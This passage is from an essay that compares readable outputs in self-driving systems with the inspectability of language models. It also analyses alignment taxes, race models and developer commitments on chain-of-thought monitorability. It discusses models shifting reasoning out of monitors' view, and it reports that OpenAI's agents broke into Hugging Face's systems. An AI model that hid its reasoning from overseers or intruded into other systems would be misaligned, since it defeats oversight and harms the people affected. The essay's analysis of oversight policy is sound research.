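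- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire in the road ahead.
- A *world decoder* uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

The parts of Waymo's driving system communicate through learned vectors, and training adjusts all of them together. But the system also produces readable outputs, including a list of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo says it keeps these outputs so that it can check the system's decisions while the car is driving, run realistic simulations at very large scale, and obtain verifiable feedback for evaluation and reinforcement learning.

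The vectors between the parts serve as a residual channel, so the readable list doesn't have to contain everything the decoder needs. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov says that nobody can list a set of variables that would be enough to drive well. A fixed list of sentence types is incomplete in the same way.

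Waymo also has a separate onboard system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "non-negotiable" for driving at scale without a human. In the same article, Waymo criticises the industry's early systems as unmaintainable because they had many specialised modules. It praises large models for learning from data what is relevant. The company thus accepts much of Sutton's argument about how to build the parts, but it doesn't want the whole system to be one black box.

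### Why Tesla and Wayve chose a single network

Tesla had a modular system and dropped it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, acknowledged in a conference talk that the old system was "so much easier to debug". Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, gave three main reasons for the change:

- Engineers found it hard to write down what people want. If a puddle covers the lane, the car can drive through it or briefly use the oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on visibility, traffic and the size of the puddle.
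- The interface between the perception and planning modules lost information. A perception module that is unsure whether an object is a pedestrian has to pass on that uncertainty, which is difficult.
- A single network takes a predictable amount of time to respond, whereas the old code could take longer in some situations than in others.

In another example, a Tesla waited for some chickens to cross a road and later drove around geese that were standing still. Elluswamy thinks the network used small cues in how the birds moved their legs, which nobody would have included in a list of perception outputs.

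Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, also appealed to Sutton, placing the system "on the right side of the bitter lesson". But he says the network can still produce readable outputs on request. It can predict the positions of objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, build a three-dimensional model of its surroundings, or explain a decision in words. Engineers use these outputs for debugging.

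Predicting objects and geometry also helps with training. A 30-second history from all the cameras comes to roughly two billion tokens, from which Tesla's network has to produce two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn a false association, and the extra predictions help it connect its actions with the right causes. Tesla can detach these tasks after training, because the car has no time to produce long explanations while driving. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy said that in the end only the control actions matter.

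This means the readable outputs don't constrain what the car does. The network could output a correct map of the road and still brake for an unrelated reason. The probes in Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments had the same limitation.

Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, has favoured a single network since it was founded in 2017. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its CEO Alex Kendall calls it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable down to the single line of code that caused an outcome. He also argues that combining hand-written rules with a learned system often combines the weaknesses of both. But he accepts that Wayve can't just add data and hope that errors disappear, and that it has to choose an architecture for which it can build a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is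 safe enough.

Wayve also retains readable structure. TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Wayve's system produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. Wayve's engineers say pre-programmed safety rules become brittle in unanticipated situations. Nissan plans to use the system in a van in Japan by March 2028, but its engineers are still assessing Wayve's approach to safety.

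The three designs compare as follows:

| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All parts together | One network | One network |
| Readable outputs | Objects, attributes and road layout | Objects, geometry and explanations, on request | Safety map and safe paths |
| Role while driving | Feed a check on each trajectory | Optional | Identify safe paths |
| Separate safety check | Yes | None in Elluswamy's account | A "safety expert" subsystem, with few published details |
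| Main reason given | Proving that the system is safe | Better judgement and scaling | Adapting to new places and vehicles |

The companies' safety figures don't show which design is better, because they measure different outcomes against different comparison groups. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, while Tesla reports at least twice as many miles between collisions when its software drives as when people drive its cars manually. Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, which Tesla doesn't, so even a fair comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of readable structure. Waymo's safety checks also don't prevent every error. *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026) mentions a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic.

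The companies also have commercial reasons to exaggerate their differences. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai claims that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale of operation. Axios notes that stricter standards would favour Waymo, which has done years of testing. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modules in their systems because investors like the idea of a radically simple approach.

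### How far the comparison applies to text

Driving has a readable format that suits the task. A trajectory is a list of positions and times, and a program can check it without knowing why the network chose it. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second) that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead, the program can reject any trajectory that continues straight on.

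The car also has to follow its trajectory, so the plan is readable and binding, and engineers don't need to force the network's internal computation through a list of human concepts. In text, the nearest equivalent is the finished sentence. A checking program can read that too, but no formula determines whether a sentence is misleading. If the plan for the Brandt passage is "describe her main post", the model could follow it exactly and still invent the post.

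Driving systems and chatbots also differ in regulation. Wayve's London service, which comes under a UK legal framework for automated passenger services, will begin with a trained driver supervising each car. Wayve told Ziady that this would help it build a safety case before it removes the drivers. Carmakers also examine a system before they put it in their vehicles, as Nissan is doing. A chatbot developer seldom has to show anyone how its model reached a particular answer, so it has less reason to build in structure that would help it do so.

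Time limits readable reasoning less in chatbots than in self-driving cars. Driving leaves very little time for it, which is why Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and Tesla treats written explanations as optional. A user who asks a chatbot a difficult question can usually wait a minute while it reasons in text.

### Whether inspection was ever the only benefit

None of these products is a clear example of a developer keeping a planning structure just so people could inspect it. Developers adopted multi-token prediction because it makes models faster and sometimes better. Plan approval does depend on people reading the plan, but users read it to get the result they want, and they can turn off the approval step when it isn't worth the time.

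Tesla's decision is the closest thing to a direct test, because the company replaced a system that was easier to inspect with one it believed would drive better. The remaining readable outputs help with training and debugging, but Tesla doesn't let them slow the car down.

Waymo's trajectory check is the strongest candidate for structure kept for inspection alone, because it exists only to examine the network's decisions. But it also makes the product safer for passengers by blocking dangerous paths. Waymo's list of objects also supports simulation and training as well as safety checks, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo would have kept it just for inspection. Similarly, Understanding AI says Waymo could remove its sensor fusion encoder if it stopped adding enough value.

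Among language models, the clearest candidate is still the limit OpenAI says it put on looping in Astra, though the text this limit was protecting also makes the model more capable.

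## Whether developers would pay for inspectability alone

A developer that keeps its model readable bears the full loss of performance, while rival companies and the public get much of the safety benefit. OpenAI's reported limit on looping in Astra is a sacrifice of this kind, and adding a concept module to a leading model would be another. Economists and AI safety researchers have studied the same incentive problem for safety measures in general, and their work helps estimate how much performance a developer could give up and still compete.

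### The alignment tax and who bears it

An *alignment tax*, also called a safety tax, is the extra cost of aligning an AI system, which means making it do what people intend. markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes in an Alignment Forum article. If aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If aligning it eliminates all of its performance, people have to choose between an unaligned system and none.

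The EA Forum's short reference article *alignment tax* credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between finding ways to pay the tax, such as persuading companies or helping them coordinate, and reducing it by making capable methods easier to align. Steerling-8B is an attempt to reduce the tax, while a company that limits looping pays it. A post titled *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility that some alignment work also makes systems more capable. For years, chains of thought helped with both alignment and capability.

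Keeping a model's plan readable is only part of an alignment tax, and that part is harder to justify than most. A readable plan gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong but doesn't itself align the model, so it is useful only if they read it and act on it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies in most industries have good commercial reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, and regulators set rules. They argue that these incentives are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who didn't buy the product, just as faulty brakes can injure pedestrians. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo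 connect monitoring models' reasoning with public safety and national security, neither of which appears in a company's accounts.

Buyers know even less about inspectability than about safety. A user can notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but can't tell whether the developer could have read the reasoning behind it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI developers, declines to recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, out of concern that public attention would push developers to tidy up the text. That concern is reasonable, but without publication customers can't compare models on inspectability.

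In a hypothetical industry, three equally large developers could each adopt a readable design for $300 million a year. Each adoption would lower the three companies' expected losses from AI accidents by $600 million in total, split equally. A company that adopted the design alone would spend $300 million and save $200 million, so none of them does it. If all three adopted it, each would spend $300 million and save $600 million. Counting harm to people outside the industry would strengthen the case for adoption without changing any company's decision.

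Askell and her co-authors list five conditions that make cooperation more likely in such cases:

- Developers trust each other.
- They gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

The size of the capability tax bears most directly on the third condition, because the tax is what a company loses if it adopts a readable design and its competitors don't. Askell and her co-authors also point out that being first isn't always an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's research. When that happens, a tax that only delays a model matters less.

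### What race models predict

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) that treats AI development as a race that the highest-scoring firm wins. Each firm can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the trade-off more explicit. Each developer divides its compute between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$:

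$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

A developer's chance of winning the market is its share of the total performance $p$ of all developers. The safety level $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so $s = 4$ means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponent $\theta$ represents the safety tax. If $\theta$ is positive, a more capable system needs more compute to be equally safe.

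Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80% probability of avoiding a disaster doubles both budgets. Its safety level changes by a factor of $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. The probability falls to about 77% if $\theta = 1.5$ and rises to about 83% if $\theta = 0.5$. A readable design with a fixed overhead roughly corresponds to a low $\theta$, and one whose compute multiplier grows with scale roughly corresponds to a high $\theta$.

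Jensen and colleagues expect $\theta$ to be small or negative in markets where only safe systems sell, such as self-driving cars. Waymo's separate check on every trajectory fits this, since it would be hard to explain if it brought Waymo no benefit. Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because that developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety, but that a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely.

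*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons companies race. Each bears only part of the risk it creates, and each wants to win the commercial contest. In Gan's model, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. Under a common rule on how much compute they may use for research, it would take 69 months. If racing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, the contest explains 65% of the extra risk compared with the common rule. If the chance is 25%, the contest explains 44%. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario as an input, so none of these figures is a forecast.

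If competition matters this much, making companies pay for the damage they cause would not be enough to make them accept a large competitive disadvantage, since they would still lose customers to faster rivals. Gan also finds that when one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less. By analogy, a company that alone adopts a readable design that puts it at a disadvantage can't expect the others to follow.

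Companies may still restrain themselves without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both lose everything in a disaster. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold. When the risk is low, both firms race at full speed. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would do better by changing its behaviour. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

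In this model, restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The same problem affects promises about architecture. Outsiders learned about Astra's loops from a news report, and a rival that had kept its own reasoning readable in return for the same restraint would have learned about them the same way.

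A constrained company may also find its promise harder to keep once it falls behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind were more likely to choose it, and participants also responded to what their opponents had done in the previous round. The result is only suggestive, because the participants didn't face a company's lawyers or investors. But a capability tax tends to put a company behind, which is where these players took more risks.

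### How long a delay the tax amounts to

Race models usually treat safety as a loss of speed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, safe developers pay a cost and unsafe ones move faster by some factor. Converting a compute multiplier into a calendar delay makes it easier to compare with the gaps between real companies.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a constrained model needs $k$ times as much compute as an unconstrained one, its developer reaches today's best performance when budgets have grown by a factor of $k$. The delay in years is therefore

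$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 5}$$

Better methods shorten the delay. Amodei guesses that they bring a fourfold gain a year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that would make effective growth twentyfold a year, the rate used in the last column.

| Compute multiplier | Delay from compute growth alone | Delay if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 1.24 | 7 weeks | 4 weeks |
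| 1.39 | 11 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |

Under the simple power law, loss gaps of 1% and 2% correspond to multipliers of 1.18 and 1.39. A multiplier of 100 is plausible for a design as inefficient as weight-sparse Transformers. By the same formula, the claimed multiplier of 0.57 for next-concept prediction gives a lead of about four months.

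Epoch AI has also measured how long the best model stays ahead, using an index that combines results from over 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top position and held it for a median of about seven weeks. A seven-week delay corresponds to a multiplier of 1.24 if only compute grows, and about 1.5 if methods improve as well. A developer with a typical lead would lose all of it by adopting a design with that multiplier.

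This comparison probably understates how much delay a company can tolerate. Some changes of leader were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, so companies often lead for longer than their models do. Epoch AI also counts every increase in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and customers seldom change supplier over differences that small.

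The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- *Compute keeps growing fivefold a year.* Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Since each dollar buys about 49% more chip performance every year, threefold spending buys roughly 4.5 times the compute, which is close to the assumed rate. But growth may slow. Epoch AI estimates that training runs, which have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Without that contribution, growth would be about 3.6-fold, and a multiplier of 2 would cost six and a half months.
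- *New methods help the constrained model as much as its rivals.* If they don't, the delay is longer than the last column suggests.
- *The multiplier stays the same.* In the earlier example with loss exponents of −0.055 and −0.060, the delay grows by one eleventh of a year, or nearly five weeks, every year. A design that started level would lose a seven-week lead in about 18 months.
- *The developer can't simply buy more compute.* Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a quarter of that went on training runs affected by the constraint, a multiplier of 1.18 would cost about $450 million a quarter. A company with spare chips could pay this and avoid the delay.

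The formula also covers only training. Overhead on every answer would raise the cost of running the model without appearing as a delay.

### What developers have promised and given up

OpenAI has made the most specific promise about readable reasoning. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI described the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. They also said OpenAI would report how well its models can control their reasoning text, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

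The commitment protects readable reasoning from training that teaches a model to write what its monitors like to see, but it doesn't stop reasoning from moving into hidden states through a better base model or a new architecture. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 study that it "may become necessary to pay" the monitorability tax as models improve, which is a forecast and not a commitment. But its November 2026 research describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases. If OpenAI needs a safety case before it trains or deploys a model, losing monitorability would directly hurt the company.

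The Frontier Model Forum's advice on architecture shows how cautious joint commitments are. It recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, until interpretability methods give similar insight. The condition "all else equal" means the advice doesn't apply when a readable design performs worse or needs more compute. If a looped network reaches the same performance with half the compute, a developer can choose it and still follow the advice.

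The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which Pachocki co-wrote, made a similarly mild request that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports safety researchers' view that Astra reasons less in visible text than earlier models, and notes that the 2025 paper had asked developers to report such changes. Pachocki's statement that OpenAI limited the loops to preserve legibility suggests that the paper had some influence. How much performance OpenAI gave up by doing so is unknown outside the company.

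Disclosure would demand much less of developers than a change of architecture, but their current disclosures are incomplete. The position paper *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how often monitors detect problems, and how much the text improves monitoring. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, wants companies to go further by regularly reporting externally verified information on how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Such verification would address the problem Fudenberg and Koh identify, because companies could check each other's restraint.

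A contributor to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, where "neuralese" means reasoning in vectors, would rather developers promise not to train certain architectures than promise to achieve "sufficient monitorability". Under the second promise, staff would have to argue about whether a model is monitorable enough after the company has paid to train it, when the pressure to release it is greatest. With a rule about architecture, the company knows before training whether the model is allowed. But such a rule could also forbid a model that reasons in vectors even if researchers had learned to read it by other means.

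Events in 2026 give some evidence of what companies will sacrifice for safety more generally. In September, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", which Fudenberg and Koh describe as slowing capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported this, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Supporting a slowdown for everyone is much easier than accepting a disadvantage that competitors don't share, and the race models predict that companies would prefer it.

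Some companies did accept setbacks without their competitors doing the same. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At fivefold growth a year, a two-week delay corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.06. The actual setback was probably smaller, since other work continued. The pause also followed an embarrassing incident that directly threatened OpenAI's business, so it is weak evidence of what the company would give up to prevent harm to others.

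Anthropic moved the other way in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. If the typical lead is about seven weeks, Anthropic may rarely have a significant one. A company that won't stop training for a known danger without a lead is unlikely to accept a similar delay just to make its model easier to read.

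The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties or limit on speed, and his model predicts that it won't slow the race. The accord could still make inspectability more useful to the companies, because auditors could examine a readable plan.

### What laws and customers ask for

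The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. The chapter doesn't require models to reason in readable text, and developers can choose other measures that reduce the risk enough. Signatories also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, so the office could at least learn of a change that weakened monitoring.

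US credit law is more specific about explanations. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

This rule creates demand for interpretable models, mostly of the kind Rudin recommends. Lenders typically work with tables of income, debts and past payments, and a short scorecard can satisfy the rule without a language model. If a lender used a language model to read documents, named concepts would help, because their contributions to each output score add up exactly. A notice based only on those concepts could still omit a factor that affected the decision through unnamed concepts or the residual channel.

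Guide Labs hopes to sell to customers with such needs. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay that the company's chief executive revised in March 2026, mentions hiring, medicine, legal work and drug discovery as fields where AI systems face strict standards. The essay names no customers, but that is weak evidence of low demand, since anyone can download and use Steerling-8B without announcing it.

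Adebayo also promotes benefits other than inspectability. He reports that suppressing the responsible concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. If independent tests confirm this, customers might choose the design because it lets them correct a model quickly, although a 29% rate of harmful outputs would still be far too high for a hospital.

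Lawyers may eventually increase the demand for inspectability. Winter (2026) argues in the legal journal article *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. But the prospect of legal scrutiny can also make companies less willing to keep readable records. In the newspaper opinion piece *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) speculates that hidden reasoning suits OpenAI because a company doesn't have to disclose what it doesn't know. He offers no evidence of this motive, and OpenAI itself published the finding that Astra was harder to monitor. The incentive still exists, because a plan that shows a model intending harm could be used against its developer in court.

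### When developers would adopt readable plans

Adoption is most likely if a readable plan has a compute multiplier below 1. Developers would then use it for performance, as they did with chains of thought, and competition would spread it. Next-concept prediction shows that a plan covering several tokens can save compute, but nobody has yet tested the same objective with readable labels at matched compute. The main objection is that the labels may contribute nothing to the saving. A developer who found that unlabelled codes worked slightly better would have a commercial reason to drop the labels, keeping the planning layer but losing the inspectability.

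A developer that is comfortably ahead could voluntarily adopt a readable plan if the tax were small and fixed. A multiplier of 1.1 would delay it by about three weeks at fivefold annual growth, and it might make up that time through easier debugging, a stronger safety case or fewer incidents. But few companies stay comfortably ahead for long, and Anthropic's revised pledge shows that a commitment can come to depend on having a lead. Any tax that grows with scale would also become harder to bear each year.

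A rule that binds every leading developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, so companies could give up more to make their models inspectable. Gan's results support this, since the companies in his study behave very differently under a common rule than when one acts alone. Such a rule would need inspectors who can verify architectures, and it would have to cover foreign companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A large company can more easily absorb a fixed cost such as labelling a whole training corpus. Lawmakers could also choose the wrong design, since nobody has shown that named concepts or readable plans reveal the kinds of misbehaviour that matter most.

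Readable models could have a smaller market even if general-purpose chatbots never use them. Banks, hospitals and public agencies sometimes have to justify individual decisions, and they may accept a weaker model to do so. Waymo faces similar pressure and has kept its readable outputs. But a specialised market may not pay for frontier training, and its customers could instead buy a stronger general model and add a separate checking system. Steerling-8B scores so far below its rivals that buying the stronger model and a checking system would often be better today.

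Fear of a disaster could also change developers' calculations. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint becomes easier to sustain as the risk to both firms rises, and OpenAI's pause came soon after its agents had caused damage. If a monitor reading a plan or a chain of thought prevented a serious incident, developers could weigh the tax against the avoided loss. But a company might instead respond to the same incident by tightening security or testing its models more thoroughly, without changing the architecture. It would probably choose those measures first if they took less time than training a new model with a readable plan.
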